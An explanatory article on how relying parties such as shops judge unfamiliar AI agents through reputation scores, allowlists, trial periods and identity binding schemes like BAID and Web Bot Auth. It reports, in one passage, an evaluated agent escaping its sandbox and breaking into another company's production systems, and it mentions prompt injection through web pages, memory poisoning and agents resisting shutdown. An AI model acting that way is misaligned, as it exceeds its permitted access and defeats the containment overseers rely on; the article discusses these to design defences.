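# Reputation, Allowlists and Trial Periods for AI Agents

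## What reputation lists and trial periods for AI agents are

Reputation lists and trial periods are two ways for a website, marketplace, bank or software project to decide how far to trust an AI agent it has not dealt with before. A reputation list records which agents, or which of the companies running them, have behaved well or badly, and whoever consults it admits, restricts or refuses them accordingly. A trial period lets a newcomer in with fewer rights, or under closer watch, until it has some record of its own. Online markets and mail servers have long used versions of both, and much of the difficulty is in working out what carries over to software that anyone can easily copy, rename and restart.

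Suppose a program arrives at an online shop's login page. It identifies itself as a shopping assistant from a company the shop has never heard of, and requests access to a customer's account so that it can order a €400 coffee machine with the stored card. It may be exactly what it appears to be. It may also be a thief's script with a stolen password, a genuine assistant that will misread the request and order four machines, or one that is following instructions that a stranger planted on a web page. Refusing the program probably loses the shop a sale, but accepting it may lead to a reversed card payment and an angry customer.

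### The parties and the terms

The program at the login page is an *AI agent*, an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as browsing, buying or writing code, with limited supervision. Specifically, it is one *agent instance*, a single running copy with its own user, memory and tools. The company behind it may be running thousands of others that evening. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between instances because two copies built on the same model can serve different users and behave differently, and so may deserve different treatment.

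The shop's customer is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that runs the assistant is the *operator*. The principal and operator can be the same person, as when a customer runs an agent on her own laptop. The shop is the *relying party*, meaning the website, marketplace, project or other agent that must decide whether to deal with the customer's agent. Terms vary between authors. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses "deployer" for an organisation that runs AI systems for users, and "service provider" for a party in roughly the shop's position.

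An *allowlist* (or whitelist) lists the agents or operators that the shop lets in, while it refuses or restricts all others. A *blocklist* (or blacklist) lists those it refuses, while it lets in all others. The choice matters most for agents the shop doesn't know, because an allowlist keeps them out by default and a blocklist lets them in.

A *reputation score* summarises reports about past behaviour, and a relying party uses it to predict or influence future behaviour. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000) define a reputation system as one that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about participants' past behaviour. A score alone may not show whether a participant has a mediocre record or no record. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before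 using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn gives anything unrated a score of 0.5 with a confidence of zero, so that the caller can tell "no signal" from "average".

A *trial period* is a length of time or number of actions during which a newly admitted agent has fewer rights or is watched more closely. The shop might accept the assistant's orders but hold each one for the customer's confirmation until twenty have gone through without complaint.

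Chan and colleagues' infrastructure paper defines *identity binding* as authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. *Trial binding* has no settled use in the literature. By extension, it here means a provisional link between an agent and an identity or service, which lapses or is revoked by the relying party unless the agent passes its trial period. For example, if the shop connects the assistant to the customer's account only for a thirty-day trial period, that connection is the trial binding.

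"Grace period" can mean either probation for a newcomer or time to fix a fault before a penalty begins. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol that includes both, under other names, for knowledge bases that AI agents write and review together. Because a newcomer has no track record, its votes carry the minimum weight and its contributions go into a queue for extra scrutiny until it has had enough interactions. An established agent whose errors look like a software bug goes into quarantine, which reduces its influence but gives its operator a chance to save its record. The episode does not count towards a ban unless the repair window runs out. Below, "trial period" always means probation, and *cure period* means the time an operator gets to fix a fault before a sanction takes effect.

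### Informing, deterring, restricting

A list or a trial can limit harm by informing the choice of whom to deal with, by deterring misconduct, or by removing or restricting an agent, whether or not it can be deterred. Calling all three mechanisms "trust" obscures the quite different facts they depend on. A shop that relies on the wrong one can still lose goods, even with an elaborate reputation system.

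*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) distinguishes between using reputation to inform and using it to deter. A web service handles every request with the same program. Some clients get worse results than others, but only by chance, so their reports together give an estimate of what the next client will get. The record works as a signal, and it is useful even if nobody changes their behaviour. A barber, however, decides how much care to take with each customer, and gains by hurrying because the customer pays either way. The record then works as a sanction, because sloppy shaves lead to bad reports, which drive away future business. The barber is better off working carefully if that loss is larger than the value of the time saved by hurrying.

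The distinction also affects how to collect reports. With the web service, one client's bad experience makes another's more likely, so a system can pay clients according to how well their reports fit with everyone else's, and set the payments so that each client does best by reporting honestly if the others do. This method isn't guaranteed to work with the barber, because two clients may truthfully report opposite things. For such cases, Jurca and Faltings propose first giving the provider a chance to admit the failure and refund the client. The client's report is recorded only if the provider claims the service was good, and if their accounts conflict, both are penalized. This mechanism still has an unwelcome equilibrium in which clients with no better alternative tolerate occasional cheating and don't report it.

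A shopping assistant is partly like the web service, since the same software serves every customer and its record at other shops ought to predict something about its behavior. But an instance can have unusual instructions or be controlled by an attacker. Its operator can also behave like the barber, for example by quietly switching the assistant to a cheaper, less capable model once its ratings are good. The record therefore has to both predict behavior and deter misconduct, and it is not obvious that one score can do both well.

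Deterrence requires somebody who minds losing a good record and who can change what happens next. The barber meets both conditions, but with an AI agent they are not met by the same party. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the consequences of a bad action fall on the people and institutions responsible for the system, not on the component that selected the action. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that because agents do not by default value money or liberty, it is unclear how a fine or a prison term would deter one, and that loss of reputation has the same problem where an agent is insensitive to it. Developers could try to build such motives in, but the same work warns that an agent that values its own money acquires a conflict of interest with its principal, and an agent that values its own freedom has a reason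 to resist being shut down.

One reply, which DeBardeleben calls partly right, is that this is the ordinary situation with autopilots and medical devices. Nobody tries to deter an autopilot. We hold the firm responsible and expect it to take care. DeBardeleben's reservation is that liability reaches the agent's action only through the firm, so the firm has to turn it into preventive controls and reviewable records before the agent acts; otherwise it mostly matters after the damage is done. For the shop, then, a responsible operator may be enough, as long as it really does lose business when its assistant misbehaves, and tightens its controls before the next order. The weak point is an operator that does not plan to keep its name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) takes up an older finding about cheap pseudonyms: where replacing an identity costs little, reputation loses much of its power to discipline.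 Johnson is less categorical than DeBardeleben about the agents themselves, and expects visible sanctions to deter those that keep memory between sessions as well as operators who are paying attention. An agent without memory, however, may carry no trace of yesterday's warning into today's session, so for these Johnson's sanctions serve as containment. (Johnson's simulation never exercised the sanctions, so this part of the protocol remains a design.)

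Restriction doesn't depend on anyone's motives. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes capability sanctions, which take away an agent's abilities, such as the right to call certain tools, from participation sanctions, which take away its access to other parties. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) imagines a whole population enforcing participation sanctions, with agents refusing service to a sanctioned agent or risking sanctions themselves. A restriction can also limit losses, which a score by itself cannot. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that when agents pay other agents, a buyer that bases payment decisions directly on a seller's reputation score may risk an arbitrarily large sum, because the score doesn't limit the amount. A shop that accepts a €400 order from an assistant with a score of 0.95 has the same problem if the next order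 is for €40,000.

Which mechanism helps the shop depends on the cause of the problem. If the assistant orders four machines because it is bad at reading requests, earlier reports from other shops would have been useful, but threatening it would not. If the operator has been skipping the step where customers confirm an order, because confirmations reduce sales, the prospect of a bad record may persuade it to restore the step. If a stranger has hijacked an honest company's assistant, neither reports nor the threat of a bad record helps much, because the company's good record is accurate and the hijacker has no stake in it. In that case, a limit already in force, such as a spending cap or a confirmation by phone, protects the shop.

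None of these measures covers an agent that enters without requesting access. According to DeBardeleben, an agent under evaluation at OpenAI escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days and some 17,600 actions. It kept pursuing its assigned objective after the containment failed. Damage to OpenAI's reputation could affect how the company runs its next evaluation, but it had no influence on the agent's individual actions. An allowlist for access requests would not have stopped the agent either, because it exploited weaknesses in the infrastructure behind that check.

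The mechanisms can also work against each other. Chard and colleagues simulated a population in which some agents always gave wrong answers, and compared ways of choosing which agents to call on. When callers chose at random or in proportion to reputation, the ratings identified the bad agents almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 1.00 and 0.94. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when bad agents are missed or good ones are flagged.) When callers used only agents above a fixed reputation and confidence threshold, F1 fell to 0.07, because low-rated agents got no more work and so nobody gathered enough evidence to identify the bad ones. Thresholds can still be useful, since an undetected bad agent does little damage if nobody calls on it. But an honest newcomer with no ratings has a confidence of zero, so it cannot pass such a threshold and has no way to earn ratings. This is the best argument for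 a trial period, which accepts a small, capped risk to learn how a newcomer performs.

### Where the idea comes from

Resnick and colleagues describe how people in a small town had reason to behave well because misconduct would damage their standing in the community. Online markets needed a substitute for strangers who might never trade again, and eBay's feedback scores became the best known. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) write that such reputations may deter cheating by traders already in the market and discourage bad traders from entering. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* that when a change to one market's rating system reduced strategic bias, buyers became more satisfied but sellers did not leave in greater numbers. Better information may therefore deter cheating without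 driving sellers out.

Email moved towards exclusion instead. *Perceptions and Truth* (2013) describes the reputation block lists that network administrators use, which draw on spam reports, firewall logs and records of password-guessing attacks to mark internet hosts as untrustworthy. Researchers on multi-agent systems were designing trust models for software agents well before language models. One such model, *DISARM* (Kravari and Bassiliades, 2016), has no central authority. Each agent keeps its own white-list of favoured partners and black-list of those to avoid, and fills both according to its own rules. An agent in an open system can leave, change its identity and come back unpunished, a problem that *DISARM* describes and that recurs throughout this subject.

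Deployed registries for today's AI agents are recent, whereas reputation systems in markets and email have long track records. ERC-8004, a proposed standard whose contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, gives agents a public registry for identities, another for feedback and a third for requesting checks on their work. Most of the registered identities are placeholders with no functioning agent behind them, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

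These lists are a form of what Chan and colleagues (2025) call *agent infrastructure*, meaning technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings and affect them. Other measures, such as further training, change the agent itself. Chan and colleagues compare training an agent to training a driver, and infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts. A shop cannot retrain a stranger's assistant, but it can use infrastructure to restrict the assistant's interactions, which Chan and colleagues observe also restricts the harm an agent can do.

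"Infrastructure for AI Agents" gives infrastructure three functions: attributing actions to agents and people, shaping interactions, and detecting and remedying harm. Reputation lists draw on all three, but they are not among the nine kinds of infrastructure the paper catalogues. It leaves whether agent IDs need a registry or a reviewing system as an open research question. The 2024 paper "IDs for AI Systems" comes a little closer, suggesting that an ID could link to an agent's prior incidents. It also suggests that financial services could admit agents without an ID but limit the rate at which they act, which is a mild form of restricted access for strangers. Both papers are proposals, and they depend on adoption. A shop gets little use from other relying parties' records if it cannot read their format, much as a restaurant cannot carry its Yelp profile over to Google.

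For the shop, and for any other relying party, the problem breaks down into a sequence of decisions:

1. What to attach a record to: the instance, the operator, the principal or some combination.
2. Which agents to admit, and on what evidence.
3. How long to keep a newcomer on trial, and with what limits.
4. How to score behaviour, and whose reports to believe.
5. How to make misconduct cost more than it pays.
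6. When to block an agent, and how to let it back.
7. How to find out whether any of this reduces harm.

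## Choosing what the record is attached to

Suppose the shop accepts the assistant's order, and four coffee machines arrive at the house of a customer who wanted one. The shop wants to record the mistake so that it or another shop can act on it next time. But the running copy that placed the order will probably have shut down by the evening, the software may change next week, and the underlying model also serves thousands of unrelated products. The shop could instead attach the record to the operator or the customer, but they will probably blame each other.

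### Five possible holders

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things that people tend to conflate when they talk about an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority that a person has delegated to it. A valid credential for one of them can prove little about the others. For record-keeping, the operator should be added, which makes five candidates, and the delegated authority matters mainly because it leads back to the principal.

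| Holder of the record | What a bad mark predicts | Who bears it | How to escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | What this copy will do while its memory and tools stay the same | Its current user, for as long as the copy runs | Restart it |
| Software configuration | What other copies with the same model, prompt and tools will do | The operator and everyone using that version | Change the model, the prompt or a tool |
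| Model | Weaknesses common to products built on the same model | The developer and every operator using the model, careful or not | Switch models, or hide which one is running |
| Operator | How carefully a company tests, limits and supervises its agents | The company, its owners and its staff | Open a new account or company, or buy an identity with a good record |
| Principal | What this person will ask agents to do | The person | Open a new account, or get somebody else to register |

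A mark against an instance is most useful when the fault lies in that copy's own history, memory or tools. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites an attack that used only queries to plant false memories in agents, with a success rate of 98.2%. If one copy of the assistant has picked up such a memory, the shop has good reason to cut off that copy and little reason yet to cut off the rest. However, a restarted copy looks new to the shop, so if it reloads the same memory, it has the same fault without the mark. Often the shop can't tell instances apart anyway. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are roughly passwords for programs.

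The configuration is usually closest to the cause of an agent's behaviour. Hu and colleagues divide it into six parts that can be replaced independently: the model's weights, the code that organises its work, its external memory, its prompts, its tools and the context it is running in. In one experiment they cite, giving the same model a different persona increased the toxicity of its output up to sixfold. A record attached to the whole configuration therefore predicts behaviour well until the configuration changes, after which nobody knows how much of the record still applies.

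Attaching the record to the model instead would be crude. Most of the agent products in the *2025 AI Agent Index* depend on three model families, so a bad mark against one family would affect a large part of the market. It makes sense for a weakness that comes from the model itself, such as susceptibility to a particular attack, but the shop still has to know which model is running. The usual document, a model card, describes how a developer trained and tested a model, but as Otsuka and colleagues point out, it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one on the card.

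Operators and principals predict a program's next action less precisely, but they persist when the software changes. The company that chose this month's careless prompt will also choose next month's. A customer who repeatedly sends agents to buy things and then falsely disputes the payments will keep doing so with a different assistant. Apart from the model's developer, operators and principals are also the only holders on the list that can care about a bad record. They can still escape a bad record, for example by buying an identity with a good reputation, since ERC-8004 identities are transferable.

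So the shop will usually want more than one record. In the case of the four coffee machines, a mark against the configuration helps to predict the next misread order, and a mark against the operator gives the operator a reason to fix the problem. A mark against the customer would do neither, and it would punish the victim if a thief had placed the order with the customer's stolen password.

### How a good record goes stale

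Antoine (2026), in *The Shape-Shifting Agent*, gives a hypothetical example from ERC-8004. An agent that checks software for security flaws has a score of 800 and earns $2,000 per audit. Three weeks into a contract, its owner replaces the model with a cheaper and less capable one. The score is still 800, and the client finds out only when the agent misses a serious bug. The owner could equally have loosened the prompt to produce reports faster, or sent the client's confidential code to a compromised server. (Antoine writes for a company that sells blockchain monitoring, which is part of the remedy he recommends.)

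ERC-8004 lets this happen because the score belongs to a registered identity, while the owner can change the link to the agent's configuration at any time. A proposed extension, ERC-8172, would require the owner to queue the new link publicly and wait a set number of blockchain blocks before it takes effect. Antoine estimates that a 300-block delay would give clients about an hour to pause their work or check the new version. But the proposal sets no minimum delay and covers only this link. It also can't detect changes to the software behind an unchanged link.

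Hu and colleagues call this *config-swap laundering*, though it can happen without any intent to deceive. Cloud providers routinely update the models behind their services without notice, so an operator's agent may change without the operator doing anything. They also describe *clean-slate laundering*, in which the operator throws away a damaged identity and starts a fresh instance, and *fork laundering*, in which somebody copies a trusted agent's behaviour by querying it many times, modifies the copy and profits from the resemblance. Fork laundering is a greater risk for a shop that judges agents by how they behave than for one that checks credentials, because the copy doesn't inherit the original's keys.

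One possible defence is to watch for the change itself. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose tying an agent's identity to its cryptographic keys, a fingerprint of its model, a fingerprint of its behaviour, and a human who is responsible for it. If the behaviour stops fitting the declared model, the relying party has grounds to suspect a swap. But even an unmodified model can give different outputs to identical inputs. A sensitive check will therefore raise false alarms about honest agents, while a tolerant one can miss a cheaper model that is nearly as good most of the time.

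### Identity binding

To survive a change of software, the record has to be attached to a person or a company. Chan and colleagues break identity binding into two steps, which can fail separately.

1. *Authentication.* Somebody establishes who the person or company is. Banks already do this under know-your-customer rules, and many websites do a weaker version when a user logs in.
2. *Linking.* Somebody connects that identity to an agent, to one instance of it, or to particular actions. An internet phone call placed by an agent, for example, could carry a tag identifying the person in control.

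Existing systems do parts of both. When an assistant uses a customer's account, the shop can attribute its actions to that account by default. But the account may lead only to a pseudonym, and there is no comparable system for agents that deal directly with each other, or for linking an agent to parties other than its user, such as an insurer that has agreed to cover its mistakes. These links can also be broken or misused. Someone can strip identifying metadata from a message and may be able to remove a watermark. Thieves can also steal an agent's ID, and their misconduct then goes on the agent's record.

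An agent can be bound to an identity that isn't public. Chan and colleagues compare the binding to a licence plate, which connects a car to its driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when needed, as an internet provider does in a criminal investigation. Or it could confirm only that a real person is responsible. An agent can also be bound to more than one party, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both.

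For the shop, the main benefit is recourse. It may be more willing to deal with a stranger's agent if it knows that somebody can find the stranger. Binding also makes it harder for one person to create many identities. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. This would have been more work if each account had needed a different verified person.

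Binding reduces privacy. Even an intermediary that keeps identities confidential has to collect and store them, and attackers may break into its database. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity, or just the threat of it, can endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowers and discourage people from expressing unusual ideas. They conclude that binding won't suit every use of agents. A shop taking a €400 order has a much stronger case for knowing that someone is accountable for an agent than a library site whose visitors' agents only read the pages. Binding every action to a person, down to each mouse click, is also probably infeasible.

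### BAID: binding an owner to a program

A valid signature shows only that the signer has the key. If a thief copies the assistant's key, or the operator puts different software behind it, the signatures are still valid. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making the program part of the identity. Its system, BAID, relies on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data used in it.

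To register an agent, the owner first scans her face, and her device stores a numerical template of it in the agent's configuration. She then passes an identity check that confirms she is a real person without putting her name on the blockchain, and receives a user ID there. Finally, she registers the agent under an identifier made from her user ID, a readable name, and separate cryptographic fingerprints of the agent's program and its security settings.

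When the agent later meets a shop, it has to prove three things. The first is that its owner is present. The device takes a new face scan, turns it into a list of numbers **v**, and compares this with the stored list **s**:

(**v** · **s**) / (|**v**| |**s**|) ≥ τ

The left side measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match, and τ is the lowest value the system accepts. The agent then proves that the fingerprint of its current settings matches the one on the blockchain. Last, it proves that the registered program carried out each step of the task. Each new proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can drop or reorder a step. The owner signs a separate credential that states what she has authorised the agent to do.

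Lin and colleagues ran their prototype on a laptop-class machine. The face check took 15 seconds to prove, the settings check 31 seconds, and each of the task's three steps between 38 and 40 seconds, for a total of more than two and a half minutes. Almost all of this work falls on the agent's side, since the shop could check the final proof, which covers the whole history, in 93 milliseconds. The delay might be tolerable for a large bank transfer, but it is long for buying a coffee machine.

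BAID deals well with an operator that secretly replaces the agent's code. Changes to the registered details leave dated versions on the blockchain, and deregistering an agent keeps its history. A new agent appears under the same user ID as the old one, so the owner's record can follow her from one agent to the next, as long as the identity check never gives one person two IDs.

However, it doesn't verify which language model the agent uses. In the prototype's design, the agent calls the model as a remote service and proves only that the answer came from the right server, such as OpenAI's. If the provider changes the model behind that server, every proof still succeeds. The proofs also succeed when a web page contains planted instructions, because the page did come from the site in question and the registered program did process it. Lin and colleagues expect the owner check to prevent attackers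 from commandeering the agent. It may stop someone who picks up the device, but it doesn't stop someone who plants instructions in a page the agent reads.

### Split-knowledge binding in China

BAID lets everyone see that two agents have the same owner, even if they don't learn her name. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system that hides even the shared ownership from businesses. They reason that a bad reputation may help other shops avoid an agent, but it doesn't compensate the shop already harmed. For compensation, a court must be able to trace the harmful act to a particular legal person, but nobody else needs to know who that is.

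The system divides the path between two state bodies. An individual starts in an application run by the State Information Center (SIC), which redirects her to the Ministry of Public Security's identity service. The ministry checks her face and returns a *pairwise reference*, a number that stands for her only in dealings with SIC. SIC never receives her name. She then installs SIC's connector software alongside her agent and registers the agent's public key. SIC issues a credential confirming that the agent is bound to a verified principal. The agent presents proof of this whenever a service requires it, and the service keeps the proof.

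From then on, the ministry can match the reference to a name but doesn't know about any agents, while SIC can match an agent to a reference but doesn't know the name. To trace an agent to a person, a legal authority has to compel SIC to hand over the reference, and then compel the ministry to identify the person behind it. He and colleagues call this *split-knowledge binding*, and they acknowledge that the split depends on institutions, not mathematics. Both bodies belong to the same state, which can compel them to cooperate. No technical control would block an improper request that came with the right paperwork, and the system doesn't notify the person traced. Each agency may log its own step, but no single overseer can currently combine the two logs to reconstruct the whole trace.

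The design's privacy protections also keep businesses from banning a principal. Suppose the shop blocks an agent that has placed a string of fraudulent orders. The shop knows the agent's public identifier, but it never receives the person's reference or her pseudonymous ID at SIC. She can register a new key and obtain a new credential the next day without another face scan. The shop can't tell her new agent from an honest newcomer's, since both have a verified principal and no history. He and colleagues concede that reputation therefore can't accumulate across one person's agents, and that businesses can't see repeat offenders. The agents in this design also run on the principal's own equipment, so there is often no separate operator whose record businesses could use instead.

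They partly fix this by revoking credentials at the level of the shared reference. All of a person's agents lead back to the same reference at SIC, so SIC can cut them off together without learning who she is. Services check credentials at every call that requires one, so a revocation takes effect at the next such call. The shop can't order a revocation, though. SIC may act only on a formal request from an authorised government agency, and He and colleagues say it remains unsettled which agencies qualify, what appeal a blocked person has, and whether blocklisting cancels existing credentials or just prevents new ones. If it only prevents new ones, someone with twenty registered agents keeps all twenty. Revoked agents can still use services that don't demand a credential, since binding is voluntary under present law.

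Another arrangement might suit shops better. The ministry's service already gives each relying party a different reference for the same person. If each shop received its own reference, it could in principle ban a person without learning her name or being able to match its records with other shops'. The shop could then link all her agents on its own site, which the design by He and colleagues deliberately avoids.

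Neither version would stop a *straw principal*, a real person who lends, sells or loses her verified identity to somebody else. Even when tracing works, it then leads to her rather than to the person using her identity. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, which they say every real-name registration system has produced. Because the face check happens once per person, one straw principal can supply any number of agents.

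The paper is an insiders' account. One author founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped to develop the platform and holds shares in the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for SIC, the national internet registry and a state data service for organisations. They wrote the paper before the public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no measurements from public use and is not evidence that the launch took place. They commit in advance to specific questions, including how much misuse occurs and how often authorities trace an agent. They also promise not to treat a low number of traces as proof of success, since it could equally mean that few people use the system. Some of the figures may never appear, because government data rules restrict what they can publish.

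### Can an agent have a reputation at all?

Hu and colleagues think all of this starts in the wrong place. They argue that a reputation can't be grounded in a language model agent, whatever identifier it carries. Drawing on biology, game theory and economics, they list eight conditions that a working reputation system needs:

1. *Persistent identity:* the party with the record is still there next time.
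2. *Behavioural continuity:* its past conduct predicts its future conduct.
3. *Iteration:* the same parties expect to meet again.
4. *Memory:* both the party and the community remember what happened.
5. *Observability:* others can see its conduct or get reliable reports of it.
6. *Sanction sensitivity:* losing its reputation hurts.
7. *Costly identity:* a new name is expensive.
8. *Social learning:* others see what happened to it and adjust their own behaviour.

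Nowak and Sigmund's work on why people help strangers gives a simple formal condition for observability. Helping at a cost *c* to give somebody a benefit *b* can persist in a population only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing the other party's reputation. If a favour costs €2 and is worth €10, people need to know each other's reputations more than a fifth of the time. Knowing a name's reputation presumably doesn't count if the party behind the name has changed.

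People roughly meet the eight conditions because they have bodies, which persist, suffer and can't be duplicated. According to Hu and colleagues, agents have four features that undermine these conditions. They are assembled from replaceable parts, and anyone can copy or discard them, so their identities aren't naturally persistent or costly. Their personas shift with a prompt or over a long conversation, so their past behavior is a poor guide, and the next interaction may effectively be with a different party. Their memory is also detachable. Because the model's weights don't change during use, an agent told that it has been punished may produce contrite language but loses the lesson when its context resets. Other agents, each in its own context, don't learn from the episode either.

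The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. Courts have never settled whether to hold each state responsible, to treat the states as symptoms, or to hold the body responsible whichever state was in control. Hu and colleagues consider agents a harder case because agents don't have even a shared body. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents and harmful if relied on, because a high score encourages people to delegate more to something the score doesn't describe. They would replace reputation with constraints set in advance, continuous monitoring and automatic intervention.

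The list mixes conditions for deterring with conditions for informing. An agent has to care about sanctions, and remember them, only if the record is meant to deter the agent itself. To inform, a record mainly needs continuity. Hu and colleagues show that agents can change a lot, but that doesn't quite show that their records predict nothing. They say that an agent's score is systematically misleading, while a human's is merely noisy. That seems right for an agent that behaves well only until it is trusted, but it is a strong claim about an ordinary shopping assistant whose operator updates it every few months, and they don't test it against scores from a working market.

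The record can instead be attached to a person or company that does fear sanctions, such as the operator, who then serves as the body in the legal analogy. Hu and colleagues accept that this works today, when most agents run on services with identifiable operators, but they expect *principal erosion* as delegation spreads. When agents delegate to other agents, the human behind them may be blamed for something she neither understood nor controlled. Eventually some agents may have no human behind them, such as abandoned agents that are still running or agents that pay for their own computing.

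The shop can refuse to deal with agents that have no principal. Long chains of delegation are harder to handle, because a sanction against the customer does little good if the fault arose four delegations away, and Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard for verifying such a chain. This limits where the reply applies but doesn't refute it. Hu and colleagues also answer the objection that companies have reputations without having bodies by pointing to the shareholders, executives and employees who suffer when the company does. An agent's operator has those people too. Hu and colleagues also warn that agent scores shift responsibility away from operators, whom regulators can reach, which is a good reason to score the operator instead.

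A shop can also give up on deterrence and try to keep bad agents out. Hu and colleagues object that "one cannot incapacitate a pattern", because the same configuration can be back seconds after an instance is deleted. This is a fair criticism of a blocklist of instances. But a restarted copy still has to get in, and if entry requires a credential tied to a verified company, or to a reference that SIC has revoked, restarting doesn't supply one. Exclusion therefore depends on listing something scarce. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, though they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation, a distinction that may not matter to the shop.

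Their replies to some other objections are stronger. They answer the suggestion that models are becoming safer and more stable by arguing that good behaviour belongs to a particular configuration, which somebody can still swap. Continual learning might give agents a memory of sanctions, but it would also keep changing their behaviour, so the record would go out of date sooner. Human identity is fluid too, but nobody can copy a person or restore her to an earlier state.

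Their own remedy keeps more of reputation than the conclusion suggests. They propose *configuration binding*, with BAID as the most serious current attempt at it. Any change to an agent's model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a re-evaluation and reset its reputation. The agent would still have a reputation, but it would be attached to the configuration. Their argument is therefore strongest against a score attached only to an agent's name, as in ERC-8004.

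Hu and colleagues leave open how large a change must be to count. Memory changes with every conversation, so a rule that counted every change would make every agent a permanent newcomer, and an operator that promptly fixed security flaws would lose its record with each fix. A shop could reduce this problem by keeping the operator's record through every update and restarting only the configuration's, with tighter limits until the shop has seen how the new version behaves. It would still need to decide which updates should restart the configuration's record, and the size of the edit is a poor guide. One added line in a prompt, telling the assistant to buy in bulk when there is a discount, could lead to more unwanted orders for coffee machines than a new model would.

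## Deciding which agents to admit

The shop will have no records for most of the agents that arrive, whatever it attaches those records to. It needs a rule for unknown agents and a way to check whether an agent that uses a name the shop knows is entitled to it.

### Default rules

The shop loses sales from new assistants until someone reviews them if it refuses unknown agents by default, but admitting them by default means it also accepts the thief's order, unless his agent is already on the blocklist.

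Which mistake costs more is partly arithmetic. Suppose the shop earns *g* on an honest order and loses *L* on a bad one, and let *p* be the share of bad orders among those that unknown agents place. Admitting these agents pays on average if

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If the shop makes €60 on the coffee machine and loses €360 when a payment is reversed (the machine's €340 wholesale price plus a €20 fee), it breaks even when *p* is 60/420, or one bad order in seven. The threshold is lower if some refused customers come back and buy the machine themselves, because the shop then loses less by refusing them. *p* will also rise if the shop accepts orders from any agent, since thieves then have a reason to send more.

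The same formula gives a very different result for browsing. Showing an agent a product page costs a fraction of a cent and may lead to a sale, so the shop can show its catalogue to almost any agent that doesn't overload the server. The gains and losses from a login are harder to estimate. An agent that logs in only to check a delivery date brings in little money, but an intruder who gets into the same account can see the customer's address and use her stored card.

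Maynard, a security strategist at Akamai, which sells protection against bots, argues that a site should set separate rules for different actions. It could let an agent browse the catalogue, for example, but still assess the risk of every attempt to check out. He accepts that blocking may be right for now at login and where money moves. However, blocking agents from a whole site turns away customers who want to buy something.

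Some banks have chosen to give agents read-only access, which lets them see an account but not act on it. Maynard considers this reasonable for now but notes that an agent can act elsewhere on what it reads. A shop would still need a rule for the many useful actions that are neither reading nor paying, such as changing an address or redeeming a reward.

Most shops seem to admit agents by default, perhaps without having decided to. Maynard cites Akamai's data for the second half of 2025, when commerce companies monitored more than 90% of AI bot activity without restricting it. They also allowed about three-quarters of the rest, so roughly 2.5% or less faced any restriction.

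### Checking a declared name

Separate rules still depend on knowing which agent is making a request. Traditionally, a program identifies itself in the User-Agent header, a line of text sent with each web request. Anyone can write anything there, so sites have also checked the internet address the request comes from. An operator can publish the addresses its agents use, and the site can check whether the request came from one of them. Or the site can do a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the domain name registered for an address, and check whether that domain belongs to the operator.

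IP address checks worked reasonably well for search engines with their own data centres. They suit agents less well, as Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. A small operator usually rents its addresses from a cloud provider, so a published address is weak evidence of which company is using it. Buying a dedicated block is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. An operator could instead share a password with each site, but it can't arrange one with every site on the web.

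### Web Bot Auth

Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, propose a signature that doesn't depend on the address. Their protocol, Web Bot Auth, is already in use, although the document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard. If the shopping assistant uses it, a request to the shop goes through four steps:

1. *Publishing a key.* The operator generates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a URL, normally in a reserved location on its own domain.
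2. *Signing.* The assistant uses the private key to sign the shop's domain name, along with the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It sends the signature with the request and normally includes the URL where the shop can find the public key.
3. *Verifying.* The shop fetches the operator's public keys from that URL, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature against the matching one.
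4. *Looking up.* The shop looks for the URL on its own list, or on one that a company such as Cloudflare maintains, and applies whatever rule it has for that entry.

In the third step, the draft requires the shop to look up the URL and the key as a pair. If the shop instead searched all the keys it has collected from agents for one that fits, an attacker could publish a key at his own URL, sign with it and claim to be a famous assistant. The shop would find a valid key and credit the request to the wrong company, which would have no way to notice.

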